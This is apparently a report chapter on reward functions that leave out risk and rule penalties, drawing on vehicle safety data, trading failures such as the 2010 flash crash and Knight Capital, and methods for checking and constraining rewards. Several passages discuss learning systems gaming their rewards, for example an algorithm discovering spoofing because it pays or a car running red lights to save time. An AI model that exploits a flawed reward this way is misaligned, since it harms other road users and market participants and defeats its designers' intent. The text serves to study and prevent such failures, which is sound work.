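Deaths are too rare for a quick comparison between automated vehicles and human drivers. US drivers average very roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Injury rates can be compared sooner, but they don't show how a system handles the rarest and worst situations. The NTSB and NHTSA are both investigating a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, causing minor injuries.

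In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims for FSD "weak and misleading". The office also criticised gaps in the data NHTSA collects. A supervised system is harder to compare with human drivers because the person behind the wheel prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused.

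## Investigations of automated trading failures

Exchanges log every order, so investigators of a trading failure can often reconstruct, to the second, what a program did, but they seldom publish what the firm built it to achieve. The flash crash of 2010 is an exception, because the program's objective was a simple target that a person had chosen. The three grades used for vehicle crashes (omission documented, omission plausible and other cause) also work for trading.

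### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The main official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, released that September. According to the report, the program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes. The same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account.

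Sellers use volume targets to avoid moving the price. A busy market can usually absorb more selling, so volume is a proxy for the number of willing buyers. The proxy fails when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, because each pass counts as volume.

Suppose the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and other traders exchange 1,000 contracts a minute independently of it. The program starts by selling 90. If the buyers keep their contracts, its sales level off at about 99 a minute. If fast traders instead buy the contracts and resell them to each other, so that each changes hands four times within the minute, the 90 contracts add 360 to the volume. The volume rises to 1,360, and the program sells 122 in the next minute. Those add 490, and the program then sells 134. Its sales level off at about 141 a minute, although no new long-term buyer has appeared.

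If each contract changes hands k times within the minute, the rule is

next minute's volume = 1,000 + k × 0.09 × this minute's volume

The pace of selling settles only if k × 0.09 is below 1, so k can be at most 11. If k is 12, the program sells 90, 187, 292 and 406 contracts in successive minutes, and keeps speeding up until it has sold everything. The price isn't in the formula, so the program won't slow down however far the price falls.

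Something like this happened on May 6. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 E-mini contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Around that time, buy orders in the E-mini market fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. Volume was therefore very high when there was almost nobody left to sell to. The exchange then automatically halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards.

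The program's selling is graded "omission documented" because the staff described a design that ignored price and linked that omission to the speed of the selling. However, the program was following a target that a person chose, not behaviour that a learning system discovered.

There is more disagreement about how much of the crash this one order caused. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were already struggling to find buyers. But Chilton also wrote that the markets "went into shock" when the program started selling.

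The staff's figures give some support to both sides. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same 13 minutes, all the investors who were reducing their holdings, rather than trading in and out, sold more than 80,000. The program therefore accounted for at most a little over 40% of this selling, a large share for one order but less than half. It sold the other 40,000 contracts after 2:45, mostly while the price was recovering, so its selling wasn't always enough to push the market down. Spoofing may have contributed too. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with spoofing E-mini futures, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

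The order probably turned a bad afternoon into a crash, but only because the market was already fragile. The grade doesn't depend on how much the order contributed, because the program would have ignored the price even on a calm day, when nobody would have noticed.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

People often mention two other failures alongside the flash crash, but neither had much to do with an objective.

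A faulty order router cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once an order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the function. In 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, and a technician forgot to copy that code to one of eight servers. On August 1, customers' orders turned the switch on, and the eighth server ran Power Peg without the counter to stop it.

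In about 45 minutes, Knight bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could block orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

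The SEC blamed Knight's controls. The firm didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, had no automatic limit on its total exposure, and didn't require a second person to check new code. The grade is "other cause" because these omissions were in the safeguards around the router, not in a score it was maximising.

The second failure began on May 2, 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London tried to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's markets regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order for $444 billion. The trader then checked the field that should have shown the order's total value. Because a price feed was down, the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

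A pop-up window listed 711 warnings but displayed only the first 18, and the trader could override most of them without scrolling down. Blocks that the trader couldn't override stopped $248 billion of the order, and missing data and closed markets stopped another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm designed to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of all the day's trades, weighted by their size. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. An index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

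The FCA found that the algorithm "performed as CGML [Citigroup's London firm] expected" and mainly blamed the lack of a hard limit on the total value of an order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a limit since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have prevented the incident. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the PRA, the UK's banking regulator, also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

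The grade for the mistaken order is "other cause". Like the 2010 program, the algorithm kept selling as prices fell, but Citigroup relied on a separate control to suspend sales of any share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The control suspended only eight of the 284 orders for individual shares. The FCA found that the old threshold would have stopped more of the selling, so the continued selling was also due to a badly set limit outside the algorithm.

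### What the Dutch regulator found

These cases all involve rules that people wrote. In 2022, the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) surveyed and interviewed a sample of high-frequency trading firms to find out whether they use systems that learn. According to its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, several firms used machine learning on a large scale, but to predict prices rather than to choose trades. A typical model estimates a price one second ahead, based mainly on the buy and sell orders waiting in the market. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in these firms' trading algorithms, though some firms expected to use it soon.

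A price-predicting model is trained to reduce its prediction errors, so it has no trading reward that could be missing a risk penalty. The firm decides separately how to trade on the predictions, and it can still fail to account for risk at that stage. A bad trade could therefore come from a wrong forecast or from betting too much on a sound one.

The AFM warned that other traders could manipulate such models, as Byrd's spoofing agent manipulated the fast traders in its simulated market. In 2022, the learning systems inside these firms seemed more likely to be victims of spoofing than to spoof others.

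The AFM cautioned that its sample didn't represent high-frequency trading in general. It also found that firms' answers depended on how it worded the question. A firm might say it didn't use machine learning in its trading, but then say yes when asked whether a learned model supplied any of the numbers its trading program used.

Adoption of AI has grown since then. Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) summarises an AFM analysis of 323 Dutch institutions, in which 53% used AI or intended to within a year. Large fund managers and firms that trade with their own money were ahead of the rest in adopting it. But "AI" covers much more than systems that learn from a reward, so the figure doesn't show how many firms could have a faulty reward function.

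The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) warns that faulty rewards are a real danger and that a self-learning algorithm might discover spoofing simply because it is profitable. It cites academic research and the boat-racing program that circled for bonus points, but gives no example from a trading firm. It also reports that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is "not widespread" and usually requires approvals that people have designed.

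### Learned systems that banks say they use

At least two large banks have said that they use reinforcement learning in their execution algorithms. This is consistent with the AFM's 2022 findings, which covered only algorithms that decide what to trade.

The best-described example is Aiden, from Royal Bank of Canada (RBC). RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research arm, explains in *About Aiden* that Aiden has to complete a customer's order within a set time, at prices that compare well with a benchmark. When buying, it "receives rewards in the form of low execution prices". Matthew Taylor, who worked at RBC Borealis for two and a half years, lists two parts of the reward in his lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*: performance relative to the volume-weighted average price and completing the trade. At each step, the agent can do nothing, trade a little or trade a lot.

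A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) benchmark can hide how much an algorithm moves the price, because the algorithm's own trades are included in the average. Suppose a share costs $10, and an algorithm sells 9,000 shares so aggressively that it gets only $9.00 on average. Other traders sell 1,000 shares at an average of $9.10. VWAP is then $9.01, so the algorithm appears to have lost its customer only one cent per share, even though the price has fallen by about a dollar. Most orders are a much smaller fraction of the day's trading, but as an order gets larger, a reward based only on VWAP gives the algorithm less reason to avoid moving the price.

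RBC's second algorithm, Aiden Arrival, instead uses the price when the order arrives as its benchmark. The algorithm can't influence a price set before its first trade, so in the example it would lose the full dollar. But if the reward is only the average price relative to the benchmark, it is still risk-neutral.

Neither public description of Aiden's reward mentions a penalty for risk or for market abuse. This is weak evidence that such penalties are missing, because each description is only a few lines long. The bank may also enforce rules outside the reward function, and RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival* refers to guardrails. Taylor's slides warn that reinforcement learning in general "may not correctly factor in risk" and suggest filtering the agent's actions or adding constraints.

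Aiden's narrow job is a safeguard, because an agent that can only sell can't run a pump-and-dump. The agents that manipulated simulated markets could choose between buying and selling, and Byrd's could also cancel its orders. This protection weakens as banks give their agents more actions. According to promotional material in The TRADE, a trade publication, Aiden Arrival has an "expanded set of trading actions" and an "enhanced reward system".

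JP Morgan's public statements are even less specific. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) described LOXM, a system that used reinforcement learning to carry out customers' orders as fast as possible and at the best price. A JP Morgan researcher told Informa Connect, a conference organiser, that it was difficult to do this while satisfying regulators, so the designers had at least considered the rules. The bank later phased out a different learned model, which it had used for currency trading since 2019. According to *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, the reasons were the model's complexity and problems with interpreting data, neither of which suggests a flawed reward function.

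### Losses by AI agents

Some newer trading systems are language models with access to money. On February 22, 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but instead sent everything it had, which the bot said was worth about $250,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

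The grade is "other cause" because adding a risk penalty to the goal would have changed little. Giving away all the money would already score terribly under any goal that rewarded profit. A cap on the size of each payment would have limited the loss, regardless of why the bot sent the wrong amount.

The AFM's 2026 report describes a larger event in which trading models may have played a part. In April 2025, an account with about 1,100 followers falsely posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, which disappeared after the White House denied the rumour. The AFM attributes the swing partly to trading models that reacted to the false news, but it names no firm or model and doesn't establish how much of the buying was automated. If models did buy, the direct cause was false information, so the grade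 is also "other cause". A risk penalty might still have led them to buy less in response to one unconfirmed post.

Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced such agents for ordinary customers in 2026, and Finder found that all five make the customer bear the risk of the agent's investment decisions. Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, although its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. That could help them identify an agent that disobeyed, but it would be less useful if the agent followed an instruction that never mentioned risk.

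### Why official findings rarely reach the objective

The SEC and the two UK regulators all blamed inadequate controls, partly because they were enforcing rules about controls. The SEC's case against Knight rested on a rule that requires brokers to have limits and procedures for automated trading, and the UK regulators applied similar rules to Citigroup. A regulator can prove that a firm broke such a rule without finding out what its algorithm was maximising. The emphasis on controls was right in these two cases, but a firm with a badly designed reward function and weak limits would probably receive much the same finding.

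A missing risk term is also hard to recognise from losses alone. Suppose a strategy makes $1 million on 99 days out of 100 and loses $50 million on the other. Its average profit is $490,000 a day, so a reward based only on profit favours it. When the bad day comes, investigators see a large loss after months of steady gains. They would see the same pattern if the firm had penalised risk heavily but badly underestimated the chance of a bad day. They would need both the reward function and the firm's forecasts to tell the two cases apart.

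Missing penalties for rule-breaking are even harder to find, because the resulting behaviour may be profitable. Regulators noticed Knight and Citigroup because of enormous, sudden losses. An agent that had learned to spoof might make money every day, so its owner would have little reason to investigate.

Firms keep the relevant details secret, sometimes even from their own staff. Taylor's slides describe the market information that Aiden uses as "core trade secrets". RBC left it out of its patent filings and shared only part of it with its researchers. The AFM has proposed that firms with self-learning algorithms should record at least every retraining, change to the objective and human intervention. It also announced that in the third quarter of 2026 it would ask a number of investment firms and banks for their annual validation reports on algorithmic trading. With a record of changes to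 the objective, a supervisor could check whether the objective contained a risk penalty on the day of a loss, and whether the firm had recently weakened that penalty.

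## Methods for specifying and checking a reward before training

Designers can check a reward function for missing penalties before training starts, whereas regulators usually start looking after something has gone wrong, and without seeing the function. Designers can use the eight checks that Knox and colleagues applied to published rewards, as well as other tools, but they can't simply copy a safety term from an industry standard. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the safety of vehicle electronics, don't define safety in a way that a reward function could use.

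### Pricing outcomes in money

Designers struggle to choose weights partly because the reward terms have different units, such as seconds, metres and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. The return of a drive would then be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over everyone it affects. Trading rewards often use money already, but Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system trained this way.

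Governments already publish a monetary value for preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. Viscusi's *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* describes it as the trade-off rate between money and the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page the department keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million as the current figure for US transport analyses in 2025 prices. The figure for 2020 was $11.6 million.

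The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants, values an hour of travel at $21.80 per person and a life at $13.7 million, both in 2024 prices. One death therefore counts as much as about 630,000 hours of delay.

With these prices, the car in the red-light example behaves better. A 30-second wait costs 18 cents for one passenger, so running the light scores higher only if the chance of killing someone is below one in 75 million. Suppose the junction is empty at night, the chance of a collision is one in 100,000, and one in a hundred collisions is fatal. Running the light then costs $1.37 in expected deaths alone, so the car waits, whereas it would have driven through with the original collision penalty of 50.

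Designers who don't price outcomes in money can end up with odd ratios between penalties. *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) gives exceeding the speed limit and a collision the same weight, 100. The designers wanted to deter both, but no plausible prices would make them equal.

Pricing outcomes doesn't make up for a rule missing from the reward, however. If the car can see that the road is clear in every direction, it may correctly put the chance of killing someone below one in 75 million and run the red light. Knox and colleagues found no natural unit for breaking the law. Passenger experience is also hard to price, because a passenger may be frightened when a car brakes late even if the stop was safe. Surveys would interrupt the ride and rely on biased answers, so Knox and colleagues wonder whether it would be better to record whether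 the passenger uses the service again.

A designer who uses official prices for deaths and travel time also builds in trade-offs that people may not accept. At the rough US rate of one death per 80 million miles, deaths cost about 17 cents a mile, the same as 28 seconds of one passenger's time. If deaths were the only harm in the reward, a car would score higher by having twice the death rate of human drivers to save 30 seconds a mile. Many people would object to that trade-off in a commercial fleet.

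Official price lists have gaps too. In its guidance on grant applications, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) had no recommended value for preserving wildlife or reducing stormwater runoff, and asked applicants to describe most noise reductions in words. In May 2025 it removed its values for carbon dioxide emissions, so a reward function that followed the department's list would have lost its climate term.

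The dollar value assigned to a life is also partly a policy choice. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) records that the department started with $2.5 million in 1993. The figure has since risen much faster than consumer prices. In February 2026, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance from 2024 that, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, had valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice that of an adult. A car maker that had used the 2024 values in its reward function and then followed the withdrawal would have halved the penalty for killing a child.

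### Comparing the reward's ranking with people's

Most people can't say what a collision is worth in points, but they can usually say which of two drives was better. Muslimani and colleagues turned this into a measure in 2025, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, the designer calculates each run's return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

alignment = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

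P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

A designer can apply the reward from the red-light example, which subtracts 0.01 per second of delay and 50 for a collision, to four drives along the same route.

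| Drive | Return | People's rank | Reward's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 30 seconds at the red light | −0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Runs the red light | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Runs the red light, then loses five minutes on a wrong turn | −3.00 | 3 | 3 |
| Waits 30 seconds at the red light, then hits a van | −50.30 | 4 | 4 |

Four drives make six pairs. Five agree and one is reversed, so the alignment is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The two drives in the reversed pair differ only in whether the car stopped for the light, so the designer knows to check how the reward function treats stopping for the light.

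Adjusting the existing weights can't fix this pair, because any penalty for delay ranks waiting below running the light. If the designer removes the delay penalty, the first three drives tie and the alignment rises slightly, to 0.71, but the reward no longer encourages the car to go anywhere. Choosing weights only to maximize alignment would therefore make the reward worse. If no choice of weights brings the alignment to 1, this suggests that a term is missing or that the person's ranking is inconsistent.

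Adding a penalty of 0.40 for running the light brings the alignment to 1, though a longer red light would reverse the order of the pair again. If all four drives had met only green lights, the alignment might have been 1 even without a red-light penalty. Muslimani and colleagues warn that similar runs can hide a fault in the reward, and recommend choosing runs that differ visibly in behaviour.

The measure can also detect a penalty that is too small, because people can rank gambles as well as single drives. In an example from the 2025 paper, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, but most people would rank it below. One pair in six is again reversed, giving an alignment of 0.67, so the score alone can't distinguish a reward that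 needs a larger crash penalty, like this one, from one that needs a new term, like the red-light reward.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the alignment score with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning, using the same small grid world with food and water as Booth and colleagues. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards. Without the score, they picked the reward that trained a better policy 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With the score, they picked it 93% of the time, and 95% when they also had a chart comparing the rankings. They also seemed to decide faster with the score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the times excluded the work of ranking the runs.

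The ranking in that study came from the task's true measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes, and participants only had to choose between rewards that other people had written. In the later lunar-lander study, where the score also helped, participants tuned the weights themselves, but Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight terms covered everything that mattered. Both studies are therefore evidence that the score helps people find better weights, but neither tested whether it helps them notice a missing term.

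Rankings may be especially useful for trading, because they need examples rather than definitions. Byrd found no programmable definition of spoofing, but a compliance officer could still rank an honest day that made $405 above a day of spoofing that made $61,764. A reward based only on profit ranks them in the opposite order, and comparing the two rankings would show the disagreement without the officer having to read the reward formula.

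### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind, and should remain unsure about others. In the paper's example, a designer expects grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which the designer never considered.

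The robot considers many candidate sets of true weights, w, and calculates how probable each is given the written reward:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot takes the written reward into account. φ lists the average amount of each feature, such as time or grass crossed, when the robot follows the written reward in the training environment. w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. A larger β means a stronger assumption that the designer is good at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate becomes more probable if the written reward scores well under it compared with the alternatives.

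The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The written reward therefore gives no information about the lava weight, and the robot stays as uncertain about that weight as it was before.

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it if it plans for the average value. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one patch of lava, while the detour takes eight steps and avoids it. If the robot thinks lava could be worth −20, 0 or +20 with equal probability, the average is 0, so the direct route scores 6 and the detour scores 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst candidate value. The direct route then scores −14, and the robot takes the detour.

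In grid-world experiments, a robot using this approach reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. A harder version gave the robot 50 numerical readings for each square and no feature for lava. The approach still worked well when the reward used the readings directly. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A car whose perception system sorts everything into a fixed list of known objects could have the same trouble.

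Inverse reward design can catch an omission when the relevant situation was missing from the designer's test environment. It helps much less when the situation was there and the designer forgot to include a term for it. If the training streets had red lights and the designer could have penalised running them, but the written reward makes the car run them, then under the method's formula this is evidence that the designer doesn't mind.

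A robot that plans for the worst also avoids anything unfamiliar, even something as valuable as a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. It also needs a reference point for "safe". One option they tried makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure, which is fine on a lawn but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Using the behaviour from training as the reference worked best in their tests. The method can't be expected to work unless the candidate rewards include something close to the true one, and the robot has to solve a planning problem repeatedly to compare them.

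Later work mostly tries to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the method combines them into one estimate of the true reward, so the designer doesn't have to find one formula that works in every environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same inference, and Gajcin and colleagues describe it as repeatedly asking the user to choose between two reward functions. They object that the user has to know all the reward's components in advance and understand their effects. For example, a user who forgot to include a penalty for running red lights would be choosing between two rewards that both lack it.

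A more recent method changes the learning process. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the reward gap as the written reward minus the true one, and aims to weaken the learner's updates wherever that gap is likely to be large. If the written reward lacks a red-light penalty, the gap when a car runs a red light is the size of the missing penalty. Such gaps are hard to locate because the training data can look normal even when the reward is wrong about red lights.

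### Repairing a reward from feedback

Gajcin and colleagues' method corrected three deliberately faulty rewards in simulation. It starts with a partly trained agent and shows the user the runs that score highest under the current reward. Omissions are likely to show up in these runs, because an agent that gains by breaking a rule missing from the reward will tend to break it there. The user marks the bad stretch and explains the objection by pointing to a feature, an action or a simple rule. For example, in a stock-keeping task whose reward had left out delivery costs, the user could object to more than five orders a week.

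The method then makes many copies of the marked stretch, keeping what the user objected to and randomising the rest. The network learns from these copies to predict the user's marks, and the penalty it adds grows if the user keeps marking the same fault. For example, a user could mark one instance of a car running a red light and give the light's colour as the reason. The network would then learn to penalise other instances, provided the light's colour is among its inputs.

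An algorithm can also learn the weights directly from people's choices between runs. Muslimani and colleagues did this in 2026 with a version of their alignment measure that an algorithm can optimise. In the lunar lander task, policies trained on the learned weights landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, about as often as policies trained on weights that participants tuned with the score. Policies trained on the task's standard reward landed on the pad in 100% of attempts.

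The method was then applied to the racing game Gran Turismo 7, whose default reward gives overtaking and collisions a weight of 0.5 each. From 118 comparisons that favoured an aggressive style, it learned an overtaking weight of 2.7 and a collision weight close to zero. When the comparisons favoured timid driving, it learned a collision weight of 2.4 and no reward for overtaking. The aggressive cars collided more but didn't finish in significantly better positions than cars trained on the default reward.

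Here the researchers wanted an aggressive driver, so removing the collision penalty was correct. But a learned reward could also lose a safety term from the original reward by accident, if the people comparing clips of ordinary driving favoured the faster car and overlooked minor scrapes.

The learning method also gives little weight to comparisons that it gets badly wrong. Muslimani and colleagues say this protects against human error and "hidden context not captured by the reward features". It makes the learned weights more stable, but a missing term is also hidden context. If people keep choosing the car that waits at a red light and the reward has no feature for lights, the method may treat their choices as noise. Designers would benefit from reading the comparisons that the learned reward gets wrong before dismissing them.

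Knox and colleagues add that most reward-learning methods only learn weights for terms that someone has already chosen. A neural network that learns a reward from raw observations could avoid this limitation, but it is harder to check, and there is no known true reward for driving to compare it with. They suggest testing learned rewards the same way as written ones, for example by comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for a parked car.

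### Rewards written by language models

Language models are trained on a lot of text about traffic law, so a driving reward coded by one may well include a penalty that a busy engineer would forget, such as one for running a stop sign. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* used rewards written by a language model to train racing agents that could compete with a champion-level agent. But racing games have no traffic lights, so this result is weak evidence about how complete such a reward would be for city driving.

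Reward code can only use what the simulator measures. The Tartu map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so even a language model that could state traffic law perfectly could not have written the right penalty. If prompted to list the data that the penalty required, the model could have included the sign type.

How the system chooses between drafts matters just as much. Suppose a language model writes two city-driving rewards that are identical except that one penalises running red lights. The system trains a car on each and keeps the reward whose car finishes its route faster without a collision. The car trained without the penalty saves up to 30 seconds at every light it runs, so the system will usually discard the reward with the penalty. To prevent this, somebody has to anticipate the violations and include them in the measure used for selection.

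Testing draft rewards by training a policy on each is slow. Muslimani and colleagues ruled out language-model tools for their user study because most of them need a full training run for every reward they try. Once people have ranked a set of trajectories, checking whether a draft reward ranks them the same way needs no training, so this check could reject many bad drafts with little compute. *RHyVE* (2026) treats rewards written by language models as hypotheses that need verification before use.

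### Situations nobody imagined

People can't price, rank or give feedback on a situation they haven't thought of. This is a serious problem for pricing, because a price list contains only the outcomes somebody put on it. It is less serious for rankings and feedback, because people only have to recognise bad behaviour, not imagine it, if something else can produce it.

Muslimani and colleagues partly trained several agents on different rewards to get varied runs. A car trained only for speed will run red lights, and a designer who had forgotten about red lights would probably notice the omission when watching it. A small random sample of ordinary drives would be much less effective because it would seldom contain a rare fault.

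*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021) presents a method that searches for environments in which the current reward is likely to produce the wrong behaviour. The designer sees these cases during development and revises the reward. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster than waiting for the designer to run into the failures.

The search can only find behavior that the simulator can produce. A simulator without school buses will never show the designer a car illegally passing one. People can also miss a violation while watching it, such as a car rolling past a stop sign on an empty road.

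Designers of self-driving cars can use the traffic code as a list of rules to check, so they don't have to think up violations themselves. For each rule, a team could stage two simulated drives, one that obeys the rule and one that breaks it and saves time. If the drive that breaks the rule has the higher return, the reward doesn't penalize the violation enough. The check can also reveal gaps in the simulator, such as a missing sign or vehicle that makes a pair impossible to stage.

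## Rules as constraints and limits outside the learned policy

Staging pairs of drives can show that a penalty is too small, but the designer still has to find a size that works, and for a red light that size depends on how long the light lasts. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids the choice. The designer leaves the violation out of the reward, counts it separately and states how much of it is acceptable:

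maximise J(policy) subject to C(policy) ≤ d

J is the expected return, C is the expected number of violations, and d is the limit. The designer still has to anticipate each type of violation, because the algorithm can only limit violations that are counted in C.

### Setting a rate instead of a weight

The usual way to solve this problem is to combine the two quantities into one score, called the Lagrangian:

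L = J − λ × (C − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty for each violation, and the algorithm adjusts it during training. It first improves the policy's score under the current λ. It then measures how often the new policy breaks the rule and updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (C − d))

λ rises when violations exceed the limit and falls when they stay below it. The step size α determines how fast λ changes.

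In the red-light example, the car gained 0.25 by running a 30-second light. Suppose the designer allows it to run one light in 100, so d is 0.01. Let λ start at zero and α be 0.05. At first the car runs every light, so C is 1 and each update adds 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 to λ. After five updates λ is 0.2475, and running the light still scores slightly higher. After the sixth it is 0.297, which outweighs the gain, so the car waits. If many of the lights last 60 seconds, the car gains 0.55 by running those and keeps doing so until λ passes 0.55. In both cases λ rises far enough without the designer having to calculate the gain.

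The multiplier doesn't settle in this example, though. Once the car waits at every light, C is 0 and λ falls by 0.0005 per update. About 95 updates later, λ drops below 0.25, and the car runs every light until the next update pushes λ back up. Averaged over training, the car runs 1% of lights, as the designer asked, but the version the team saves at the end runs either all of them or none. Setting d to zero fixes this for red lights, because λ then never falls. It doesn't work for collisions, because no moving car can be guaranteed to avoid them, so λ would keep growing.

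Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue generally for constraints over fixed penalties. They give a small mathematical problem in which, for every fixed penalty weight, the solution either ignores the limit or sacrifices far too much to satisfy it. The basic multiplier update doesn't converge on that problem either, but a damped version finds the right answer. In another test, they required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 reached it. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight, and none of their experiments involves driving or trading.

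Their argument about accountability seems more important for missing penalties. A team can describe lowering a penalty weight as routine tuning, but raising the permitted rate of red-light violations from one in a million to one in a thousand changes a stated requirement. A supervisor can see that change and test whether the car meets either figure. *CORAL*, the driving system with a large red-light penalty, sets that penalty by hand as a constant, so a reader can't tell from it how many red-light violations its designers would accept.

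### What an average allows

A system can stay within a limit on its average violation rate and still break a rule every time in one place. Suppose a city has 1,000 equally busy junctions, and a car always runs the red light at one of them and never at the others. Its violation rate is 0.1%, well within a limit of 1%, but everyone who uses that junction faces a car that never stops for the red light there.

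Most methods sum the violations over all situations and apply a single multiplier (*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes an alternative in which the multiplier depends on the situation. The penalty can then rise at a junction where violations happen without making the car overcautious elsewhere. This requires enough data about each kind of situation to detect violations there, which is hard to get for rare situations.

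Limits on averages also handle severity poorly. Like a fixed collision penalty, a limit on the number of collisions treats a scrape and a death alike. If the limit is instead an average of one dollar of harm per drive, a car can have one $10 million crash in 10 million drives and still meet it, as long as it causes no other harm. A designer who is particularly concerned about such crashes needs a separate limit for them.

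### Ranking the rules

When rules conflict, no policy can satisfy all of them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi and colleagues proposed handling such conflicts with a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that each rule assigns a number to a planned path, which is zero if the path obeys the rule and larger for worse violations. A rule can also be a preference, such as one for a comfortable ride.

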